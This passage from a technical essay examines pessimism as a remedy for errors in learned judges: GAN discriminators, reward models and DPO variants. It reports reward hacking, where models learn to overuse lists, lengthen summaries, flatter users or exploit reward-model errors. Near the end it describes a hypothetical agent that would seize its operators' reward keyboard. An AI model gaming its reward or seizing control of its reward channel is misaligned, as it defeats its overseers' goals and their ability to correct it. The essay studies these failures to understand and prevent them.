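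In a self-tuned version, the generator also learns λ. Its loss includes a small bonus for raising λ, to keep it from settling on the most lenient setting. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the generator first lowered λ, which made its task easier, and later raised it.

Even the harshest setting isn't quite the counterpart of clipped double Q-learning, which takes the smaller of two estimates separately for each action. Durugkar and colleagues choose the harshest discriminator for the whole objective. Suppose two discriminators treat real samples alike, but score two generated samples differently:

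| | Ordinary sample | Overrated sample |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Discriminator 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Smaller score for each sample | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Averaged over both samples, log(1 − *D*) is −0.51 for the first discriminator and −0.71 for the second, so the first is harsher overall. The generator therefore learns only from the first discriminator, which gives the overrated sample a score of 0.6. Taking the lower of the two scores for each sample would have replaced that 0.6 with the second discriminator's lower score.

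All the discriminators keep learning, whichever of them the generator faces, which matters because an ensemble can degenerate if only its strongest member learns. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, observed this in some games where a strategy trained against an ensemble of opponents. One opponent was always the strongest, so the others never improved. To prevent this, they trained every opponent, giving the stronger ones more weight.

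### Why a harsh judge can leave no gradient

Lowering all of a critic's estimates equally leaves their slope unchanged, but a discriminator's scores can't fall below 0, and they flatten out as they get close to 0. In the original objective, the strength of the generator's training signal, measured on the log-odds scale, equals the score *D*, so a generator whose samples score 0.001 gets a signal 500 times weaker than one whose samples score 0.5.

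Averaging helps because the generator still gets a useful signal when only one discriminator scores its samples well above zero. If one discriminator scores every sample at 0.001 and another scores every sample at 0.3, the average signal is about 0.15, compared with 0.001 from the lower-scoring discriminator alone. Many GANs instead change the generator's loss to −log *D*, whose signal has strength 1 − *D* and is therefore strongest when the score is low.

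The discriminator's signal can be strong but still uninformative. Durugkar and colleagues point out that a low score indicates which samples the generator should produce less often, but not which ones to produce instead. The generator may then shift probability to another region that also has no real data. The problem is worst when real and generated samples don't overlap at all. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) notes that the discriminator can then separate them perfectly without giving the generator any useful direction. One remedy it describes, DiffusionGAN, adds the same kind of noise to both sets of samples before they reach the discriminator.

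### What the experiments found

Durugkar and colleagues compared generators in pairs, by scoring each one with the other's discriminators. Positive numbers are better, and a version's total score is the sum of its margins over its rivals. These are the results on MNIST, with standard deviations for the margins:

| Generator trained against | Total score | Margin over the single discriminator |
|---|---|---|
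| Self-tuned mixture | 0.127 | 0.089 ± 0.036 |
| Average | 0.007 | 0.018 ± 0.027 |
| Harshest | −0.034 | 0.011 ± 0.024 |
| Single discriminator | −0.122 | |

Only the self-tuned version's advantages are larger than the noise. It beat the average by 0.020 ± 0.009 and the harshest by 0.028 ± 0.019. The average beat the harshest by only 0.013 ± 0.015, so this experiment can't tell whether harshness helped or hurt. (The published margins add up to slightly different totals, such as 0.137 for the self-tuned version, but the ranking is the same.)

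The comparison with a single discriminator is also weaker than it looks, because the single discriminator used the modified loss, −log *D*. In a larger comparison of six versions, a single discriminator with the original loss scored 0.030, ahead of the versions that used the average of several discriminators (0.005) or the harshest of them (−0.091). Using several discriminators therefore had no clear advantage in itself on MNIST.

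Durugkar and colleagues didn't report a result for the harshest discriminator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They also reported Inception scores, which use a trained image classifier to rate how recognizable and varied the generated images are. Higher is better for both measures.

| Generator trained against | Pairwise, *N* = 2 | Pairwise, *N* = 5 | Inception, *N* = 2 | Inception, *N* = 5 |
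|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.172 | 0.180 | 5.88 | 5.96 |
| Mixture with λ = 1 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 5.77 | 6.00 |
| Self-tuned mixture | −0.055 | 0.122 | 5.54 | 5.96 |
| Single discriminator | −0.167 | −0.313 | 5.74 | 5.74 |

On CIFAR-10, the self-tuned version was no longer the best, and with two discriminators it had the lowest Inception score of all. The plain average won both pairwise comparisons. With five discriminators, the three mixtures had nearly equal Inception scores, each a little more than one standard deviation above the single discriminator. The benefit seems to come from having more discriminators rather than from making them harsher.

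A moderate preference for harsher discriminators may still help. In *Multi-objective training of Generative Adversarial Networks with multiple discriminators*, Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues weight each discriminator by 1/(η − *l*), where *l* is the generator's loss against it and η is a limit above all the losses. With losses of 1 and 2 and a limit of 3, the harsher discriminator gets twice the weight. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report better images than with the plain average or the mixture of Durugkar and colleagues. More discriminators also gave more variety. On a dataset with 1,000 digit combinations, the generator produced about 777 with 8 discriminators and all 1,000 with 16.

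In *Dropout-GAN*, Mordido, Yang and Meinel (2018) ignore a random subset of the discriminators in each generator update, which is similar to REDQ's use of a random pair of critics. They measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images; lower is better. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity face photographs.

| Discriminators | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
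|---|---|---|---|
| One | 21.7 | 104.2 | 53.4 |
| Two, always used | 24.9 | 106.5 | 52.5 |
| Five, always used | 21.5 | 95.8 | 45.9 |
| Five, each ignored half the time | 19.3 | 89.7 | 38.1 |

Adding a second discriminator made the results worse on two of the three datasets, but using five improved them on all three. Randomly ignoring some of the discriminators improved the results further. These gains can't come from pessimism, because the generator in this method is trained on the sum of the remaining losses, not on the lowest score. A more likely explanation is that the generator can't rely for long on the errors of any one discriminator.

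### Remedies that do not lower the scores

**Gradient penalties.** A generator exploits the slope of the discriminator's errors, so one remedy is to penalize steep slopes while training the discriminator. The common R1 penalty is proportional to the squared slope of the score at real samples. An error of 0.1 sin(*x*) has an average squared slope of 0.005, while an equally high but ten times narrower error, 0.1 sin(10*x*), has an average squared slope of 0.5. R1 therefore mainly penalizes the narrow peaks that mislead a generator most, without making the discriminator pessimistic about unfamiliar samples. However, it applies only at real samples, so it limits the score of a sample like C only indirectly.

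In one set of CIFAR-10 results, a GAN with a gradient penalty had an FID of 31.8, compared with 37.3 for a similar one that used clipping. *StocBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate random processes, combines the R1 penalty with five discriminator updates per generator update to keep the discriminator ahead of the generator. This suggests that a strong discriminator isn't harmful as long as its slope remains informative.

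A discriminator trained on too few real images memorizes them. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained GANs on subsets of a large collection of faces. In each run the generated images improved and then got worse, and the decline began sooner with less data. Meanwhile the discriminator scored held-out real images more and more like generated ones. It also came to rely on a handful of features, so the generator could produce images that were nonsense in every other respect.

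The discriminator scored the held-out images too low. These were realistic images that it hadn't memorized, and a pessimistic correction would have increased the errors by lowering the scores further.

Karras and colleagues instead randomly shift, rotate or recolor both real and generated images before the discriminator sees them. If the rotation were always applied, the generator could learn to produce rotated images too. Sometimes skipping it prevents this, because upright images are then more common than images at any other angle, and the generator can match that pattern only by producing upright images. In their tests, the generated images did not pick up the changes as long as each change had a probability below about 0.8.

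The right amount of augmentation depends on the data, much as the best level of pessimism depends on the task. Strong augmentation worked best with 2,000 images, but every kind of augmentation was harmful with 140,000. Karras and colleagues therefore adjust the augmentation probability during training. They raise it when the discriminator scores more than about 80 percent of the real training images above 0.5, a sign of overfitting, and lower it otherwise. This worked better than the best fixed probability. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the best published FID from 5.59 to 2.42.

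*Deceive D* (2021) goes further and presents some generated images to the discriminator as real, to reduce its confidence. This is nearly the reverse of pessimism, and it has a drawback. If a fifth of the "real" images were generated and the generator were stuck at C, the optimal discriminator would give C a score of 0.17 instead of 0. Ghojogh and colleagues warn that a similar technique, which raises the discriminator's target for generated samples, can leave the generator with too weak a training signal to move away from places where real data are rare.

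In *Top-k Training of GANs*, Sinha, Zhao and colleagues (2020) update the generator using only the samples that the discriminator scores highest. They start with the whole batch, because early scores are unreliable, then gradually reduce the share they use, to three quarters of the batch in their tests on artificial data.

Those data formed 25 clusters, so Sinha and colleagues could check whether an update moved the samples in the right direction. Updates based on the lowest-scored samples pushed samples away from the nearest cluster, even samples that were already close to it. Dropping these updates raised the share of samples near a cluster from 85.6 to 95.5 percent, and from 40.3 to 54.7 percent when there were 100 clusters. On CIFAR-10, it improved the FID of all eight GANs they tried, for example from 19.0 to 17.9 and from 9.2 to 8.6.

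Top-*k* training favors samples with high scores, so it should make the optimizer's curse worse, but the selection is mild. If the scores are normally distributed, keeping the best three quarters raises their average by only 0.42 standard deviations, while the single best of 256 samples would be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. The discriminator also keeps learning, so a sample that the generator favors by mistake soon loses its high score. Top-*k* training would be much riskier with a frozen discriminator.

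### Adversarial losses in recent systems

Much recent work on image generation uses diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many steps. Researchers often add a discriminator when they train a faster model to do the same in one or two steps. According to *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025), a GAN objective alone is enough to convert a diffusion model into a good one-step generator.

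These systems try to improve the discriminator instead of lowering its scores. A common design, used in *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026), freezes a copy of a diffusion model and trains only small additional networks on top of it. The discriminator starts with image features the diffusion model has already learned, and fewer of its parameters can overfit. In that paper, the discriminator's "real" examples are images from a slower eight-step model, not photographs. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) uses two discriminators, one for the finished image and one for its compressed representation. Because their inputs differ, they are less likely to share an error than two copies of the same network.

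In language models, the discriminator's score serves as a reward for sampled text, and the main difficulty is keeping the discriminator up to date. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, point out that a discriminator trained only on the newest answers can forget old mistakes. In the three-point example, once the generator stops producing C, the discriminator gets no more samples of it. Its score for C may then rise again and draw the generator back. To prevent this, they take half of each discriminator batch from earlier versions of the generator.

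Old samples also make the reward more stable. Suppose the teacher gives one of two kinds of answer 80 percent of the time, and the student currently gives it 20 percent of the time. The optimal reward for that answer is then 2.77 higher than for the alternative. If earlier students gave it half the time, mixing in their answers reduces the gap to 2.01. The reward still favors the same answer, but a temporary change in the student affects the reward less.

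In tests with two student models, including old answers in training improved scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training on fresh answers alone. The discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once instead of six times. Ma and colleagues also prove that old answers make the reward more accurate, but the proof assumes that these answers reduce the reward's noise by more than the bias they add.

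Updating the discriminator can itself make training unstable. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), a model learns to accompany a melody with chords. A discriminator rewards it for realistic chords, to keep it from raising its main reward with unrealistic shortcuts. Updating both models together made learning unstable, so the method adjusts the discriminator's updates to the reward it has recently given. That reward is −log(1 − *D*), where *D* is the discriminator's score, and it grows without limit as *D* approaches 1. An error that raises the score from 0.90 to 0.99 doubles the reward from 2.3 to 4.6, so a discriminator that updates too slowly can still give the model a strong incentive to exploit its errors.

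## Optimizing a learned reward model

A GAN's discriminator can learn from every new batch of samples because nobody has to label them. A language model's reward model learns from human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually train it once and freeze it. Training the language model then resembles offline learning without bootstrapping, because no new judgments correct the reward model when it overrates new answers.

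Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model converts the answers' scores into the probability that one beats the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher should win 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, a method called maximum likelihood.

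### The true reward rises and then falls

Training a language model against a reward model often improves its answers for a while and then makes them worse, even though the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

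They compared two ways of optimizing. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, which is exactly the choice that Smith and Winkler analyzed. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, using the proxy's scores for its own sampled answers. For both, Gao and colleagues measured how far the final answers had moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-*n*, they calculated it as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 5.9 for a thousand samples and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, these curves fit the gold score well:

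$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces it, with different values for each method. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the best-of-*n* gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data from up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

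Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains eroded more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same data didn't improve the gold score, but four times as much new data did. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with one of 6 billion, the larger model gained less from optimization because it started out better. But the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

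### How much of this is the optimizer's curse

Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward is then the proxy score, shrunk toward the average by the same fraction as in Smith and Winkler's correction. If the true reward and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 10 answers has an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average true reward of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The disappointment grows from 1.09 to 2.29, but so does the true reward. Selecting on this kind of noise makes the forecast too high by half of the apparent gain, but it can't make the answers worse on average.

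The fall must therefore have another cause. It could come from heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues think it more likely that the reward model fails on answers unlike its training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. They attribute most of β to such failures, and interpret the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores as the effect of noise.

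Noise in a reward model and false rules learned from its training data may need different remedies. Noise varies between training runs, so comparing several reward models can reveal it. A false rule that longer answers are better comes from the data, so every reward model trained on those data may learn it. Both kinds of error cause harm because optimization selects for answers that score highly, including very long ones if the reward model overrates them.

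The experiment leaves out misspecification, because the gold model is right by definition. People sometimes choose an answer that only looks good, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still reward such answers.

### How far the data can support optimization

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, *K* the allowed KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If true rewards are independent and normal, no method can gain more than

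$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data impose a limit because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and nothing is known about the rest. The best possible result is to find the best of those 2*M*, and the highest of many normal values grows very slowly with their number. With *p* = 1, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by only about 37 percent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests letting the KL divergence grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

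The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80 percent for √*M* and 57 percent for *M* itself. Plain log *M* explained 99.0 percent, and did slightly better than √log *M* when a third of the labels were wrong, so the results establish slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted sampled answers, without training a language model against the proxies or testing human preferences.

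Their theory also doesn't predict a fall, because it assumes the proxy equals the posterior mean of the true reward, and choosing by posterior means causes no disappointment on average. This guarantee doesn't extend to a reward model trained by maximum likelihood.

### Staying close to the original model

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is to subtract from the reward a multiple of the language model's KL divergence from its initial version. A change that increases this divergence then improves the objective only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

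Gao and colleagues found that the model's gold score at a given distance from its starting point was the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) object in *Helping or Herding?* that a KL penalty doesn't address the reward model's errors. A developer wants the language model to move away from its starting point wherever the improvement is certain, but the penalty is the same for certain and doubtful improvements. The penalty in conservative Q-learning has a similar weakness.

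### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested pessimism more directly. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways. One was the plain average and another was the lowest score. The third was the average minus a multiple of the variance:

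$$\bar{r}(y) - \lambda\,\text{Var}\big(r_1(y),\dots,r_5(y)\big)$$

Subtracting λ times the variance from the average score is close to using a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead. If four reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7, its average is 3, its lowest score is 2 and its variance is 4. With λ = 0.5, its penalized score is 1. If all five models give another answer 2.5, that answer has a lower average but ranks higher by both lowest score and penalized score. Doubling every score would double the average but quadruple the variance, so the right λ depends on the scale of the rewards.

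Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in some experiments, flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-*n* sampling up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. Neither pessimistic rule showed any overoptimization, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

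Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably lowered the final gold score.

The disagreement among the reward models supports this explanation of why pessimism helped. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the average score, but only about 20 percent when it trained on the variance-penalized score. Training on the average evidently led the language model to favor answers that only some of the reward models overrated. Four or five reward models were enough to get most of the benefit.

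*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues against using additional reward models because each one takes more memory and computation. It looks for an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to a reward model they already have.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less favorable conclusion about ensembles. They asked whether reward models differ enough that comparing them would reveal their errors. For each of three model sizes, they pretrained five models from scratch (pretraining is the initial training on a large body of text), then made five reward models from each for every task. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task, with some pairs sharing a pretrained model and others not.

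All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. When one reward model chose an answer, others with the same pretraining also scored it highly, while those with different pretraining scored it much lower. Reward models built on the same pretrained model inherited some of the same errors.

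Separately pretrained ensembles therefore worked better. Eisenstein and colleagues let each ensemble or single model choose the best of up to 64 summaries and used a larger reward model to compare the result with an ordinary summary from the original model. At the largest size, using the average score of each ensemble, the chosen summaries won this often:

| Judge that chose the summary | Win rate |
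|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Pessimism helped little here. The plain average usually did as well as or better than the average minus the standard deviation, and taking the minimum was generally worse. The pessimistic rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summaries. Both ensemble studies found that using several reward models helped, but their results differ on whether the lowest or penalized score is better than the average. One possible reason is that Coste and colleagues added label noise, which made their reward models' scores differ much more from the start.

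Taking the minimum across an ensemble also requires the reward models' scores to be comparable. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predicted preferences. If one reward model scored every answer 5 points lower than the others did, the minimum would usually be that model's score, and the ensemble would offer little protection. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the average of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

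A calculation shows why shared errors are so harmful. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 equally good answers, and we select the one with the highest average score from an ensemble of five reward models. Each reward model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how the result depends on the correlation between the reward models' errors on the same answer.

| Correlation | Overestimate of the chosen answer | Standard deviation of the unshared errors |
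|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.51 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 3.11 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

As the correlation rises, the overestimate more than doubles while the disagreement within the ensemble disappears. A penalty based on disagreement is therefore smallest when the overestimate is largest.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in practice. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of the answers used a list format, and people didn't prefer those answers. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers used lists, even when the reward came from an ensemble of separately pretrained models. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. The individual reward models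 rewarded the same habits, so combining them didn't help.

They suggest this is because ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They recommend measuring how far an answer is from the training data instead of relying on disagreement between the models alone.

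An evaluator that shares the reward model's errors can also miss overoptimization. A large reward model trained on the same preferences detected less of it than PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on them. Similarly, if the gold model in the gold-model experiments rewards lists or length more than people do, its score can't reveal that a policy uses them more than people want.

### What pessimism guarantees when learning from comparisons

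Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that a reward model can fit its data well and still lead to bad choices. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features of the prompt and answer, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. With more comparisons, maximum likelihood estimates the reward more accurately, but only for the kinds of differences between answers that appear in the data.

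Suppose people compare answers A and B a thousand times, but compare C with A only once. C's true score is 1 point lower than A's, so C has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives C the highest score the reward model allows, because a higher score always makes the single recorded win more likely. A language model that maximizes this score will choose C, and another thousand comparisons of A and B won't change its choice.

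Zhu and colleagues show that, for any number of comparisons, there are problems in which maximizing the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average. A pessimistic version, which lowers the score of answers that the data represent poorly, has a loss of at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability 1 − δ after *n* comparisons. As in offline reinforcement learning, this requires good coverage of the best policy's answers. The proof treats the features as fixed and correct, so it doesn't apply when a neural network has learned misleading ones.

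Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the change in an answer's log-probability, relative to the original model, as that answer's reward, so the language model also serves as the reward model. DPO can still overoptimize this learned reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) adds pessimism to DPO with a method called PEPO.

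PEPO divides the comparisons among *L* copies of the language model, each with its own small set of trainable weights. In the version covered by the proof, each copy also lowers its estimates, by more when it has less data. If an answer wins 3 of 4 comparisons, its estimated advantage drops from 1.10 to 0, as if it had won 3 of 6. If it wins 300 of 400, the advantage drops only to 1.08. After a correction that puts the copies on a common scale, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any copy assigns to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1.

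For example, suppose one copy gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Without the correction, the minimums are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which become 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14 when rescaled to sum to 1. PEPO therefore favors the first answer, on which both copies agree. It can draw answers from one copy and reject some, but this takes longer when the copies disagree. Most of the experiments use a faster approximation that combines the copies' probabilities one token at a time.

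Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's loss relative to any other policy shrinks in proportion to √(*C*/*N*) for *N* comparisons, where *C* measures how well the data cover that other policy. If that policy always gives an answer that makes up a tenth of the data, *C* is 10. Earlier versions of pessimistic DPO had similar guarantees, but required each answer's probability under the process that produced the data. PEPO doesn't, which is useful when the answers come from a proprietary model whose probabilities aren't available.

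The proof assumes finite lists of prompts and answers, with a separate estimate for each, and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound grows in proportion to the number of possible answers. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ answers, so for a real language model the bound is far too large to guarantee anything. Even for 10 prompts with 10 possible answers each, the theorem requires about 35 copies to guarantee pessimistic estimates with 95 percent probability, while the experiments worked best with two or three.

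Those experiments are encouraging all the same. With ordinary DPO, the rate at which the trained model beat the original rose for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then fell sharply. With enough copies, PEPO's win rate rose and stayed up. The next table compares it with two earlier pessimistic methods, each at its best epoch:

| Language model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
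|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. Using too many copies lowered PEPO's score on the 7-billion-parameter models because each copy was trained on less data. All the copies also start from the same pretrained model, which was the main source of shared errors in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. Training the copies on separate data can make their noise more independent, but it can't remove errors that come from the pretrained model.

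### Refreshing the reward model

New human judgments could correct shared errors, because people would see the long answers or the lists that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit. If developers train a new reward model *k* times, at equal distances along the way, the predicted gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

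Under this formula the highest attainable gain is proportional to *k*, so four rounds would produce four times the gain of one. The gain can't keep growing this way indefinitely. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. Refreshing leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

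Chi and colleagues compared a frozen discriminator with an updated one, and only the frozen one led to runaway answer lengths, which supports the general idea. But their discriminator could always compare the student's newest answers with the teacher's. A reward model for human preferences needs people to judge the new answers, and a few hundred judgments may not be enough to correct it. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would still help as much if the reward model were refreshed regularly.

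### Image generators that follow the reward's slope

Language models usually learn from the scores of sampled answers because words are discrete. Pixel values are continuous, so a diffusion model can learn from the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to every pixel, just as a DDPG actor learns from the gradient of its critic's estimate with respect to the action. This pathwise gradient has to pass back through every step that turns noise into an image.

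In an invented example, a 512 × 512 color image consists of 786,432 numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward model's error has a slope of 0.001 with respect to each of them. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction of that slope raises the score by 7.9, although a viewer would hardly notice. Changing each number by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.009, and the best of a thousand such changes raises it by only about 0.03. A real generator can't adjust each pixel separately, so it gains less, but following the slope still leads it to errors that random sampling would almost never find.

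*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced such a method, called DRaFT, and deliberately demonstrated the danger. Given prompts for a bear, a dog and a mouse, DRaFT produced adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a classifier, in this case into labeling them as cats.

*Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning did. This shows that using the reward model's gradient makes optimization more efficient, but the rewards are that model's own scores. Checking whether the images also improved would require comparing them using people or an independent judge, as Eisenstein and colleagues did for text.

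When AlignProp, a similar method from *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), passed the gradient back through every step, the model collapsed. Stopping the gradient after a randomly chosen number of steps fixed this. DRaFT also has a version that uses only the last *K* steps, and *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) notes that cutting this to a single step made learning substantially more efficient. Shortening the gradient's path may help because gradients through many steps are unstable. It may also limit how much of the image the reward model can change, since the last steps mostly settle fine detail, but neither effect makes the reward model's score more accurate.

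Some more recent methods don't retrain the generator. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes several that instead use the reward's gradient to adjust the starting noise or the encoded prompt for each image. This avoids the computation needed for retraining, and a bad result affects only one image. But these methods still search for whatever the reward model scores highly, so they can exploit the same errors. Many newer reward models for images are built on large models that process both text and images. A better reward model has smaller errors, but reward models built on the same large model may share the errors that remain.

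## Does pessimism generalize? The argument premise by premise

Pessimism helped offline critics a great deal and reward models in some experiments, but it did little for discriminators. Justifying it for every learned judge would require a general argument, and Jin and colleagues' guarantee for offline learning suggests one.

If no estimate is too high by more than its penalty, the option with the highest pessimistic score is worth at least as much as any familiar option's estimate minus that option's penalty. If the familiar option has an estimate of 6 and a penalty of 1, the actor's choice is worth at least 5, however many bad options the judge overrates. For this guarantee to make any learned judge safe to optimize, six premises have to hold:

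1. The judge measures the right quantity, so its only fault is estimation error.
2. The estimated uncertainty is large wherever the error is large.
3. This is still true after an actor has searched for the highest score.
4. The penalty keeps up with the error as the search reaches more extreme options.
5. Some well-understood option is good enough to fall back on.
6. New data would not correct the error anyway.

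### A judge that is certain and wrong

In an invented example, a company wants a chatbot to give accurate answers but trains it on customer ratings, which reward accuracy and flattery equally. A plain answer has 8 points of accuracy and none of flattery, while a flattering answer has 5 points of accuracy and 4 of flattery. After millions of ratings, the judge that predicts them gets the totals of 8 and 9 exactly right. Its uncertainty is zero, so the pessimism penalty is also zero, and the chatbot learns to flatter. More ratings would not fix this misspecification, because they can only reduce the judge's uncertainty about the totals.

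One reply is to treat the goal itself as uncertain. Suppose the company adds a second judge, trained on experts' checks of accuracy, which scores the plain answer 8 and the flattering one 5. These are also the lower of each answer's two scores, so pessimism now correctly picks the plain answer.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply this idea to an agent whose operators type its reward on a keyboard. Two theories fit everything the agent has seen. In one, the reward is whatever number someone enters, so the agent would earn a very high reward by seizing the keyboard. In the other, the reward is how satisfied the operators are, so the agent would earn a low one. An agent that judges each plan by the worst plausible prediction therefore doesn't seize the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter describe this argument as informal and inconclusive.

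Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that uncertainty about the goal is enough to prevent the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The researcher Stuart Armstrong had argued that an agent can avoid this problem by keeping a probability distribution over possible goals and maximizing their average. Demski objects that a mixture of slightly wrong goals is another slightly wrong goal. Suppose the true goal has a weight of 0.4 and a wrong one has 0.6. An option worth 0 by the true goal and 10 by the wrong one averages 6, so the agent prefers it to an option worth 5.9 by both. In his rough analysis, a goal is guaranteed some influence only if it has more than half the weight.

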